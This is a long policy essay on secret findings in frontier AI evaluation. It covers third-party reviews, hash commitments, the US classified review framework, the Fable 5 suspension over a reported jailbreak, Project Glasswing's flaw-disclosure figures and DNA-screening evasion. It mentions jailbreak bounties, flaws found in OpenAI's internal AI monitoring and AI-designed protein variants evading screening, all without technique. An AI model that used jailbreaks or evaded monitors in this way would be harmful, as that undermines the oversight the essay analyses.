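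SecureBio published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report before it began work on the August one. As a lowest-tier evaluator, it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. SecureBio may well write what it thinks, but a favourable review under these terms deserves less weight than the same review from METR, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one.

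OpenAI has allowed more disclosure in some reviews than in others. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, Sato listed on METR's behalf what the public version lacked: details of the assurances OpenAI had given, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. None of it had affected METR's conclusions. The terms were stricter when METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages while the public received a broad summary, and that the reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

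Protecting a live security system is a better reason for secrecy than most, and the summary did describe the flaws as serious. But readers can't tell whether it includes the worst one. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness next time, and the terms Apollo obtained in November are more open on this point.

### Assurance levels

A company can call its model "independently assessed" after any of these reviews, although they differ greatly in depth. To remedy this, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. At each higher level, auditors depend less on what the company chooses to tell them. At AAL-1, they examine a particular system for a limited time. At AAL-4, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods meant to hold up even if the company tries to deceive them.

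These assurance levels describe how much confidence a reader can have in the result, whereas the access levels AL1 to AL3 of Charnock and colleagues describe what a reviewer receives. A reviewer might be able to change a model's internals and still provide little assurance about the company, for instance if the company had trained another model and never mentioned it.

METR's May review belongs near the bottom of the scale, because it was limited in time and relied partly on Anthropic's own summaries. The embedded team should do better, since it can look for documents itself and stay long enough to see whether the company keeps its promises. But it is still far from the top, because six people with no access to the model's architecture could not rule out that somebody was hiding something. Apollo may examine its four claims very thoroughly, but it has to trust OpenAI whenever it relies on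 an attestation.

A stated level would help readers who have no time to study the terms of each review. They could not use it to judge whether the model is safe, because an auditor can do excellent work and conclude that a company's claims are false. Auditors would be tempted to overstate their own level, so someone else should check it.

### What a hash can prove

Reviewers can also publish a document's hash, or fingerprint, so that they can later prove to outsiders that the document existed by a certain date. This is called a *hash commitment*. With SHA-256, the usual method, the hash is a string of 64 characters. Even a tiny change to the document produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second document that matches.

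Suppose that on 1 March a reviewer writes "The filter let through 12 of 100 test requests" and publishes only the hash of that sentence. The developer repairs the filter, and on 1 September the reviewer publishes the sentence. Anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the one from March. If the reviewer had changed the 12 to a 2, the hashes would not match.

As described, the example would let a reader work out the secret in March. There are only 101 possible results, from 0 to 100, so a reader who knows the wording can compute all 101 hashes and see which one matches. To prevent this, the reviewer adds a long random number to the sentence before computing the hash, and reveals the number together with the sentence.

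Outsiders also need to be able to verify when a hash was published. A company could add a hash to its own website in June and label it March, so it should lodge the hash with an archive or public log that it doesn't control. Someone could also fake foresight about three yes-or-no questions by writing a document for each of the eight possible combinations of answers, publishing all eight hashes, and later revealing only the document that turned out to be right. Readers can rule this out if the author says at the start what each hash covers and promises to reveal every document.

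Even with these precautions, the hash proves only that the document existed. If the filter let through 20 requests but the reviewer miscounted, the hash will still match the document that reports the wrong number.

The same limit applies to the hashes that Anthropic published for the unpatched flaws Mythos Preview found. Until a maintainer has fixed a flaw and Anthropic publishes the matching document, a sceptic knows only that Anthropic had written something down. After that, experts can test the flaw itself to check whether the finding is correct.

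The method would also suit redacted audits. METR and Redwood could publish a hash of the 61-page report on OpenAI's monitoring. If a court or legislature later obtained the report, the public could check that nobody had altered it. For a short redaction, such as a single figure for the growth in computing power, the random number would be essential.

### Reporting a failed safeguard

A hash is most useful for a secret that will eventually become public. Secrets about software flaws usually do, because the finder can publish without permission after the customary 90 days.

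Channels for reporting flaws in biological safeguards are more confidential. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single prompt that would get its model to answer a set of dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. OpenAI selected the participants, who had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and anything they found. OpenAI set no date after which they could publish.

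It is reasonable to keep a biological jailbreak secret for much longer than a software flaw, and perhaps for good, even though a jailbreak can be quicker to fix. A developer can repair a jailbreak on its own servers and protect every user at once, whereas a software flaw stays dangerous until people install the patch. But the same technique may also work on other developers' models, and developers cannot repair open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The answers a jailbreak produces may also help someone make a pathogen, and repairing the model would not undo that.

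That argument applies to the prompt and the model's answers, but it is much weaker for the fact that a safeguard failed. If five developers each run a confidential channel and a researcher reports a technique to one of them, the technique may still work on the other four developers' models. The developers could warn one another in confidence, or a government institute could receive the reports and pass them on.

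The public needs less detail than that. A developer could publish how many people had tried to break its biological safeguards, how many had succeeded, and how many days each repair took. An attacker would learn very little from those numbers, but outsiders could tell whether the safeguards had held that year or had hardly been tested.

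## Secret findings as grounds for government decisions

Governments have begun to act on secret findings about AI models. In June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two of its models, and the company took both offline for everyone. Customers lost access without learning what was wrong with the models. When a government keeps its evidence secret, outsiders have to judge the decision by who did the testing, what powers the government used, and whether anyone independent could check the result.

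### What a state reviewer adds, and what it costs

A private evaluator can measure whether a model helps with one step of an attack, and an intelligence service may know that a hostile group is stuck at that step. AISI lists the ability to build national security information into evaluations as a benefit of state testing. It adds that detailed risk modelling often requires highly sensitive information about specific paths to harm and the people who might take them. A state reviewer also has no model to sell and doesn't depend on a developer for its next contract. If legislators give it the power, it can demand access that a private evaluator has to request.

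The classified knowledge that makes a secret finding valuable also makes it hard to check, so mistakes are more likely to survive. Suppose a government tests 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous, and its test correctly classifies 90% of the dangerous models and 90% of the harmless ones. The test flags 9 of the 10 dangerous models, but also 9 of the 90 harmless ones, so half of the flagged models are harmless. Any imperfect test for a rare danger has this problem. Developers and other laboratories could challenge these mistakes if the findings were published, but in sealed findings they remain until somebody with clearance notices them.

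State reviewers also have interests, though theirs are political rather than commercial. A government buys AI, wants its own industry to win, and quarrels with particular companies. CAISI, the American testing centre, lost a director over one such quarrel in the spring of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that officials pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, after four days, although he had given up his Anthropic equity to take the job. White House officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute.

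### The British and American institutes

AISI and CAISI both test models under voluntary agreements, and neither can compel a developer to take part. On 5 May 2026 NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that developers had not released. AISI's total of 30 up to 2025 counts models, and one model can be evaluated several times, so the two totals don't show which institute does more.

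Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, so an intelligence analyst can work on a test without telling the company everything she knows. The TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies, gives regular feedback. The results help officials understand what the models can do, and they also go to the developer, which can choose to improve its product.

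AISI has described how it decides how thoroughly to test a model. It begins with automated tests, which take one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. If these show a worrying increase in ability, testers spend another one to two weeks on manual work, such as custom elicitation and new attacks on the safeguards. A large jump in capability leads to a third tier, with full expert red-teaming and sometimes experiments on how much the model helps human users, which can take several weeks. If "several" means three, all three tiers take five to seven weeks. AISI called the scheme a work in progress and did not know how reliably a reassuring result in a less intensive tier predicts the result in a more intensive one.

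Both institutes have published some results, such as AISI's scores for Mythos Preview, but never the hazardous material itself. CAISI published less after June. Gizmodo, citing unnamed sources in the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews while they implemented a new executive order. An attacker learns little from a score on a hacking exercise, so a general pause is hard to justify as protection against misuse. It also makes selective publication easier. A government that published its tests of Chinese models but not American ones would mislead readers even if every score were correct.

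CAISI has no permanent basis in law. Lawmakers had introduced bills to give it one, but none had passed by May. An official can silence or reorganise the institute without a vote, so it cannot reliably guarantee any promises that it and developers make to each other.

### The review framework of 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and code security, decides whether a model crosses the threshold after consulting other officials. Agencies share the assessments with developers "as appropriate".

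The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and then help the government choose those partners. Thirty days is about the same as the EU Code's 20 business days, and would be long enough for AISI's first two tiers but seldom for the third.

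The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that gives excellent advice on pathogens but is mediocre at hacking would not be covered. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer who thinks the NSA misjudged its model would have to find another law to sue under.

The White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August and kept it private. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. Keeping the benchmarks secret is easy to defend, because a developer who knew the questions and the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it. This reason doesn't apply to the procedure, such as who decides, how long it takes and how a developer can object. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework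 under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details, which left allied governments without them as well.

Some of the framework's content leaked. In August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining "state of the art". It excludes open-weight models, although they have been reaching the same hacking ability as closed models four to seven months later. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on incident reporting found that people were still asking who reviews the models and which ones count, and one source paraphrased the definition as "you know what I mean".

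Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reports that Protect Democracy, an American legal non-profit, requested the framework's text under the freedom of information law and sued. It received 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. Its lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, called secret criteria "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". In mid-October the framework was still unpublished, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed as an open question whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, AISI could no longer check an American finding before release.

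Secrecy also affects competition. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large companies have read the rules, while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, summarising Politico's reporting, adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google saw a draft and submitted joint comments. They asked the government not to interfere with A/B tests, in which a developer compares versions of a model during development, and the White House agreed. The rule may be sensible, but the three companies it governs helped to write it and nobody else could comment.

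Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask how it would decide that a model was a national security risk, which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. This format would work well here because all four questions are about procedure.

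The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside is in a position to catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, because they have secure facilities and staff with security clearances and take no money from developers. The agencies would still make the final decision.

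In the invented example above, a second assessor that is also right 90% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the first's, would confirm about 8 of the 9 correct flags and about 1 of the 9 wrong ones. Nine out of ten confirmed flags would be correct, instead of half. But nearly 2 of the 10 dangerous models would get through, instead of 1. The second assessor would also help less if both used the same classified benchmark, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

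### Voluntary on paper

The order rules out mandatory licensing, and Just Security argues that the president could not have imposed it without authority from Congress. But a government can also use procurement, research funding and export controls to make a company cooperate, according to Campus Technology. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation, whose politics are very different, reached a similar view in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

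The best evidence for their claim comes from events that month, before the framework existed. These include the action against Anthropic and OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers whom the administration had approved. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reports that OpenAI did so at the government's request and said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. A company whose main rival has just lost two products will find such a request hard to refuse.

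### Powers to demand access or an audit

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents from developers. Under Article 92, it can also evaluate a model itself if the documents don't settle whether the developer complies, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts and require access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

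The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It has to give reasons when it asks for access, and the developer generally has a right to be heard before a measure takes effect. The findings may still be confidential, and the Act requires developers to report serious incidents to regulators rather than to the public. These powers apply to models on the EU market, so it is much harder for the Commission to use them on a research model that a company never sells, like the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

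Illinois SB 315 requires independent audits of large frontier developers instead of having the state examine them. Auditors can look at a company's practices over time, which isn't possible in a 30-day test of one model. But a state government has no intelligence service to tell the auditors what attackers are working on.

Congress has passed no equivalent. The main proposals differ most in who could stop a model:

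| Measure | Status | Who examines the model | Who can stop it | Dangers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary | Federal agencies; the NSA's director decides whether it is covered | Nobody, under the order itself | Cyber |
| American AI Security Act | Bill introduced on 10 November | NSA, for 30 days with a possible 30 more | Release generally depends on carrying out the NSA's recommendations | Cyber, chemical, biological, radiological |
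| Anthropic's draft bill | Pitched privately to lawmakers, reported in October | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Biological weapons, loss of control, cyber |
| EU AI Act | In force, compulsory | The Commission or experts it appoints | The Commission | Systemic risks |

MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act. Its sponsor, Representative Josh Gottheimer, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. His bill allows a model's release if the government misses its deadline, so an agency can't block it by doing nothing. This rule also gives an understaffed agency a reason to approve models it hasn't finished testing.

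CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk to Commerce, and no other agency could suspend a model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that last provision after June. The draft would also let developers pay their evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI found the draft fairly reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors that bill, wants oversight in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted in Nolan, 2026).

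The November elections gave Democrats majorities in Congress. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan support for binding rules on frontier models but considers their scope and timing uncertain under divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The administration meanwhile continued voluntary measures. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies in the White House Accord agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year.

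### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, as a safer version of Mythos for ordinary users. eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* reports that the company received an export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday. The directive required Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States". A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent the directive (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

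CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. But the ban included Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company said it couldn't sort users by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers.

The directive cited national security. Anthropic's statement, which TechYes' *Anthropic fable mythos ban ai shutdown* (2026) reproduces, described the underlying finding as "a narrow potential jailbreak" and denied that it justified recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Much of the public evidence therefore came from the company under suspicion, which had an incentive to play down the problem. The official's confirmation established that the letter was real but provided no evidence for the finding.

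One outside expert, Alex Stamos, had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer. Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, told reporters that he found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. He also said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis.

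Stamos's opinion is informed, but it covers only the evidence he saw, and the government may have had more. If officials knew, for example, that a particular group was already using the jailbreak against a power company, a comparison of models wouldn't reveal it. Amazon is not a neutral party either. Stamos's claim is still strong on the point he addressed, because switching off Fable protects very little if a user can get the same help from a model that anyone can download.

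The remedy is also a poor match for the reported problem. An American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, and the ban shut out foreign employees who might have helped fix it. The ban fits export law better, because US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. An essay from the Harvard Law Review considers even this a strained fit, because the outputs a user might request don't exist yet, and the Commerce Department's own export bureau has said that potential access alone is not a release. In May 2025, the department had also rescinded the rule that would have created a control category for model weights.

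There is reason to suspect political motives, because the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a national security risk and the two were in court. The limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol two weeks later weaken that suspicion somewhat, since they show that officials also worried about a company they got on better with. But OpenAI negotiated a limited launch, while Anthropic received an order on a Friday evening. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the directive a "standardless export letter" based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts. He also noted that Anthropic's chief executive had argued that month that the government should have the power to block dangerous models, with third-party assessment and protection against favouritism.

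The suspension lasted nearly three weeks, according to CNA's October report. AISI was testing Mythos 5 again by late July, so at least some foreign nationals had access by then. The length of the suspension is weak evidence of whether it was justified. The government has a decent case if Anthropic repaired a serious flaw in that time, but a much weaker one if officials withdrew the finding or traded it for something else in negotiations.

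### What each side could have shown

None of the parties had to publish the jailbreak to let outsiders judge the decision better.

| Party | Could have shown | Would have kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | The type of flaw, the number of attempts and successes, the same figures for other public models, and the repair that would end the ban | The technique and any intelligence about who might use it |
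| Anthropic | The directive with technical details removed, the number of accounts on which the technique appeared, and test results before and after a repair | The prompts and the model's harmful answers |
| Stamos and Amazon | The models and tasks compared, the scores, and any business ties | Working examples |

The comparison with other models would have been the most useful item. If the technique got harmful help from Fable in 60 of 100 attempts and equivalent help from a freely downloadable model in 55, Stamos would be largely right. If the second figure were 5, the government would have found a danger that Fable added. Neither figure would tell an attacker how to use the technique.

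Publishing a few figures would have drawn little extra attention to the jailbreak, because the shutdown was already worldwide news and Anthropic had used the word "jailbreak". Officials might still object that confirming any jailbreak invites people to look for it, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Intelligence about a specific adversary would be a better reason for silence, but even then Commerce could have published a hash of its evidence on 12 June so that a court could later check the evidence against it.

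A state tester in another country, such as Britain's AISI, could have given a second opinion under seal. The directive, read literally, also prevented this, because AISI's British staff are foreign nationals. A ban meant to contain a hazard should exempt named testers who already handle such models securely.

### Closed hearings and cleared advocates

Courts have dealt with secret evidence for a long time. Britain introduced *special advocates*, security-cleared lawyers who represent somebody excluded from part of a hearing, for immigration cases in 1997, and extended closed hearings to civil cases generally in 2013. A case runs roughly as follows:

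1. The government asks the judge to hear certain evidence in private because disclosure would damage national security.
2. A special advocate takes instructions from the excluded party, who has seen only the open evidence.
3. The advocate reads the secret material. From then on, the advocate needs permission to discuss the case with the excluded party.
4. In the closed session, the advocate argues that the government should disclose more, questions its witnesses and looks for holes in the evidence.
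5. The judge issues an open judgment and, if necessary, a closed one.

The third step is the weak point, because an advocate may find a suspicious fact that the client could easily explain but be unable to ask the client about it. In *AF (No 3)* (2009), Britain's highest court required the government to tell people under severe security restrictions enough about the allegations to let them instruct their advocates. Lawyers call this summary a *gist*. Two years later, most special advocates still told the government that closed procedures were inherently unfair.

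The case most similar to Anthropic's is that of Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank that the British Treasury cut off from the City of London in 2009 over alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. The Supreme Court quashed the order in 2013, partly because the Treasury had singled out one bank without a good reason and hadn't let it respond first. At the government's insistence, the judges had held a closed session. They read a secret judgment but found nothing in it that affected their decision. The procedure showed that the government had overstated the need for secrecy, but it took more than three years.

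American law has only parts of this system. Lawyers with security clearances can advise the court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance, and a separate statute governs classified evidence in criminal trials. In *Ralls* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company forced on security grounds to sell its wind farms had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. A developer in Anthropic's position could argue for at least the same right.

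A cleared advocate would have a better chance of challenging AI evidence than most other intelligence, because testers can repeat a jailbreak, count the successes and try it on other models, while nobody can rerun an informant's conversation. The advocate would need an independent technical adviser with clearance and access to the model. The ban on talking to the client would also matter less. Anthropic already holds the dangerous model and has to learn the technique to fix the flaw, so the government has little reason to hide the core evidence from it. Only the classified threshold and the intelligence about adversaries would have to stay in the closed part of the case.

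Such a hearing would therefore meet most of a developer's objection to secret findings. It would also make it riskier for officials to use the findings as a political pretext, because they would have to defend the evidence before someone whose job is to attack it. It would help the public less, since they would still see the verdict without the test behind it. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security. Still, an open judgment with a gist of the evidence and the comparative success rates would tell customers much more than a letter from Commerce did.

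Speed is the main practical obstacle. A jailbreak may need action within hours, and the June suspension ended before most courts would have scheduled a hearing. Congress could let officials suspend a model at once but have the order lapse after, say, 14 days unless a judge extends it after hearing from a cleared advocate. Under that rule, the government would have had to defend its evidence on Fable 5 by 26 June, about a week before the suspension ended. Anthropic's draft bill already has a federal judge make the decision, and a cleared advocate could challenge the government's secret evidence before that judge.

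## Using sealed access to build defences

Suspending a model keeps attackers from using it for a while, but the weaknesses it could exploit remain until somebody repairs them. So a finding has to leave the sealed study and reach people who can act on it before attackers learn of it. In software, a finding passes through five steps: discovery, confirmation, notice, repair and disclosure.

### From a finding to a fix

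A model searches the code under seal and produces *candidates*, suspected flaws that nobody has checked. To confirm a candidate, a security specialist reproduces the fault and grades the damage an attacker could do with it. Models now produce candidates much faster than specialists can check them, so the first backlog forms at this step.

The finder then sends a private report to the maintainer, the person or team responsible for the code. In May 2026 Anthropic said that several open-source maintainers were severely short of time and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly. If the finder agrees, confirmed flaws pile up without the maintainers knowing about them.

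Fixing a flaw takes more than writing a patch. SRLabs, a German security firm, points out that in open-source software a maintainer has to accept the report, merge a fix and ship a release, and then everyone who builds on the code has to adopt it. A flaw fixed in March may therefore still be open on most computers in June.

Disclosure comes last, after the customary 90 days or about 45 days after a patch appears. The deadline puts pressure on a maintainer who is ignoring a report, but it doesn't help one who is already working through a hundred of them. If that maintainer can't fix the flaw in time, the finder has to either publish it unrepaired or keep it secret for longer.

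If a dangerous capability lies outside software, the people who could defend against it may never be notified. If a study shows that a model gives good advice on pathogens, there is no maintainer to write to, and the people who could respond may be spread across a health ministry, a vaccine company and a DNA manufacturer.

### A clearing house for dangerous capabilities

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to solve this problem in the United States. A *dual-use capability* is roughly what the other literature calls a dangerous capability, but the term also reflects that defenders may be able to use it. The scheme is loosely based on how security researchers report software flaws. *Finders*, who may be developers, government testers or independent researchers, report capabilities they come across to a *coordinator*. The coordinator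 sorts the reports and passes the important ones to *defenders*, the agencies and companies that can act on them. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the public finds out.

They asked Congress to appoint the coordinator inside government and to strengthen the duty to report. They also wanted a lead agency for each kind of risk, since no one was clearly responsible for newer ones such as deception by models. Developers would write response plans in advance and accept reports from independent researchers. In one of their examples, a developer discovers before release that its model is good at hacking, and works with the government to use that skill to protect critical infrastructure. Anthropic did something similar two years later, although without a public coordinator.

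The proposal's weak point is the definition of what to report. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed considered the existing definitions too vague. A developer that fears punishment for not reporting may overwhelm the coordinator by reporting everything, while one that doubts its legal protection may report too little. Capability reports also differ from software reports in what can be done about them. A maintainer can remove a flaw reported in a software product, but if a report warns that attackers will soon gain a new capability, the response may be a new vaccine stockpile, or there may be no response.

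Parts of this system now exist. The United States lost its compulsory reporting in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that required it. Executive Order 14409 only partly replaced it, with voluntary access for cyber capabilities. The companies in the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and capabilities of concern. No American law has yet created a coordinator for all dangerous capabilities. A developer that finds a dangerous capability usually decides for itself which defenders to tell, as happened when Project Glasswing began.

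### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing produced two sets of figures, because partners searched their own systems while Anthropic searched open-source code.

After the first month, Anthropic said that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which handles a large part of the internet's traffic, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. By October, the partners' total for April to July was at least 129,000 verified flaws. Including another 5,500 from Anthropic's own scanning, more than 33,000 were high or critical. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) adds that more than 9,300 patches had been released by then.

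The partners did the counting themselves. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the data came from 33 reports by organisations that sorted their findings in different ways, so 9,300 divided by the total, about 7%, should not be read as a repair rate. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners answered the survey. The total is probably an undercount, but the factor of five is a guess about the partners who did not answer, and those with good results may have been more likely to answer.

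Outsiders can follow the open-source work more closely. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the totals for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November. A dash in the table means there is no comparable figure.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | – | 6,376 |
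| Confirmed by those firms | – | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | – | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The November figures cover all Claude models, not just Mythos Preview. The outside firms had reviewed only about one candidate in six. Of the 5,087 reports, 1,862 had gone through the firms, and Anthropic had sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers. The company says it and its partners have confirmed many more flaws than they have had the capacity to report.

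Maintainers had patched 6% of the reported flaws in May and 12% in November, but reports were arriving faster than patches. Maintainers added 532 patches in the 164 days between those counts, or a little over three a day. At that pace, the 4,458 reported flaws without a patch would take nearly four years to clear even if no new reports arrived. The real backlog is somewhat smaller, because some reports are wrong and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

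Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, is much harsher. His *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists a hash for each finding, and calls the result a staggering failure. He found that the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings since early September but only 15 fixes. Neither he nor Anthropic explains why the ledger shows 217 fixes and the dashboard 629. His comparison of 217 fixes with 37,966 candidates is unfair, because it includes candidates that nobody has reported and so nobody could fix. As a share of reported findings, the ledger's fixes come to 4%, compared with 12% for the dashboard's, and 4% is still a poor result after seven months.

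The ledger marks about 1,670 findings as duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) uses that label for a finding that turned out to be the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own, so Garrity seems to misread it when he takes the duplicates as a sign that other people found the same flaws while Anthropic withheld them. His objection to the 94% figure, the share of reviewed findings that the outside firms confirmed as real, is stronger. That figure includes flaws somebody had already reported and flaws the maintainer is unlikely to fix, so it overstates how many useful reports a maintainer will get.

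He has separately tracked 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and found evidence that attackers had used only two. He treats this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It is weak evidence either way, because attacks would also be rare if maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers knew about them.

Public models can also find serious flaws, but the sealed Mythos model seems to be better at it. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6, released to the public that day, had already found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source libraries. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models and complains that Anthropic withholds the details that would settle the matter. Mozilla's experience suggests that he overstates his case. It fixed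 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but effort alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

A better model for finding flaws doesn't help much, though, when repair is the slower step. In three weeks, companies using a public model, Opus 4.7, in Anthropic's code-scanning product patched more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. This is probably because, as Anthropic says, the companies were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Sealed access to Mythos was probably worth having for finding subtle flaws and proving that flaws were exploitable. It wasn't needed to produce more reports, since public models could already produce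 more than maintainers could handle. Keeping unrepaired flaws secret was necessary whichever model found them.

In October, Anthropic launched a wider programme called the Cyber Mission and conceded that Project Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough (Anthropic, 2026).

### Screening DNA orders

Repair went better in a biological case with fewer people to notify. Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each request with sequences from known toxins and pathogens. But a protein's effect depends largely on its shape, and quite different sequences can fold into similar shapes. A team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz at Microsoft wanted to know whether AI design tools could rewrite a dangerous protein so that the software no longer recognised it.

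*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025, tested four screening programs on more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern. The team generated the variants with openly available design software, working entirely on computers and making none of the proteins. Two programs flagged most of the variants, a third gave mixed results, and the fourth let most of them through.

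The researchers treated this like an unpatched software flaw. They had started in October 2023 and spent about ten months working privately with the makers of the screening programs and with biosecurity officials. Three of the four programs received updates. After the updates, the programs caught on average 97% of the variants that looked most likely to keep their harmful function.

The remaining 3% matters because an attacker needs only one variant that passes screening and works. But the attacker wouldn't know which one, and the ranking is based on predicted shapes that nobody has confirmed with the actual toxins. The repair also helps only at DNA companies that screen their orders, and many countries don't require them to.

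The paper describes the method and the overall results but leaves out the variants and some of the code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation in Geneva, holds the withheld material in tiers by hazard, under a system that the flu researchers of 2012 did not have. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and sign an agreement before they receive it. Microsoft paid for an endowment to keep the service running. The rules allow the organisation to release material that is no longer sensitive.

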